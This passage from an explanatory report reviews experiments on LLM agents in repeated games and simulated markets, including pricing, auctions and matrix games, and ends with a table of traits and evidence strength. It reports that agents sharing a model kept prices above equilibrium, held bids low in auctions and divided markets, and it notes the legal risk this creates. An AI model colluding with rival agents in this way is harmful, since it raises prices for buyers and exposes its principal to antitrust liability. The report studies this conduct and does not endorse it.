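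Prices stayed high when demand changed randomly. This is only limited evidence about misunderstandings, because each agent could still see exactly what its rival had charged. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones also made little difference, with an average price of 1.685 compared with 1.689, although in theory it should make price cuts more attractive.

The agents could also hold back from competing when they were the buyers. In a repeated auction where two bidders valued the item equally, the equilibrium bid was the full value, which leaves no profit. Agents averaged a profit of 11.5% of the item's value per auction when their prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several products to sell cooperated in another way,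 by dividing the market between them.

These profits carry a legal risk for the principal. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." They also report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted generative AI for pricing. Their experiments used only simulated markets, so the results don't show what any of these companies earned.

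### Do matrix games predict how deployed agents behave?

A matrix game, which is fully defined by a table of payoffs, leaves out much of an agent's work. Each player has two labelled moves, knows every payoff and sees the other's moves correctly. A purchasing agent has to judge what its supplier wants and whether a late delivery was deliberate, and it can respond with a complaint, a smaller order or a new contract. Since just rewording a matrix game can change a model's play, one might expect few of the results to carry over to a real purchasing department.

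Some of the results support this objection. The tit-for-tat instruction that worked in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma did not carry over reliably to their splitting games. GPT-4 retaliated for the rest of the match in Akata and colleagues' matrix game, but its price cuts in Fish and colleagues' market faded after several periods. A seller that relied on the matrix result would have expected the first discount to start a permanent price war.

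The comparison is more encouraging for GPT-5.2, which opened with cooperation and retaliated against defectors in Anwar and Georgalos's game, and kept prices above the equilibrium in Fish and colleagues' market. However, it played people in one experiment and copies of itself in the other, and the prompts and amounts of reasoning also differed. Both were laboratory experiments in which GPT-5.2 earned no money for a real principal. Their agreement is weak evidence that a matrix game can predict how an agent behaves at work.

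The best reply to the objection is the limited claim that these games isolate abilities an agent needs in any repeated relationship, such as noticing that a partner has stopped cooperating. An agent that keeps giving to a permanent defector when the prompt states every payoff has a weakness worth fixing before it negotiates for anyone. But an agent that passes this test may still miss a defection hidden in an invoice. Matrix games are therefore an easy way to rule agents out, and the agents that remain need testing on the actual task, with its real terms and with counterparts that try to exploit them.

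The table shows which trait would serve a principal in each situation, and how good the evidence is.

| Situation | Trait that pays | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner that reciprocates but sometimes slips | Quick return to cooperation | Calculation from Payne and Alloui-Cros's profiles | Sound arithmetic, but old models and pooled data |
| A partner that always defects | Giving up after one more offer | The same calculation | Strong if the agent can identify such a partner |
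| A person who can talk to the agent | Stating a cooperative rule and keeping it | Anwar and Georgalos | Moderate: one recent model, student participants, two locations |
| A person who cannot talk to the agent | Cooperative opening, then prompt retaliation | Anwar and Georgalos; Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Moderate for the risk of exploitation, weak for the remedy |
| A partner that can leave and is costly to replace | Not exploiting it | Calculation only | Weak: no direct test |
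| A counterpart that knows the agent's model | Enough firmness to make defection unprofitable | Calculation from the profiles; Duffy and colleagues | Weak: people used such knowledge poorly |
| Two sellers with the same model and prompt | Restraint, with retaliation that fades | Fish and colleagues | Strong for simulated profits, but with legal risk |
| A rival seller with a more aggressive prompt | Readiness to cut prices in response | Fish and colleagues | Moderate: 21 simulated markets with GPT-4 |
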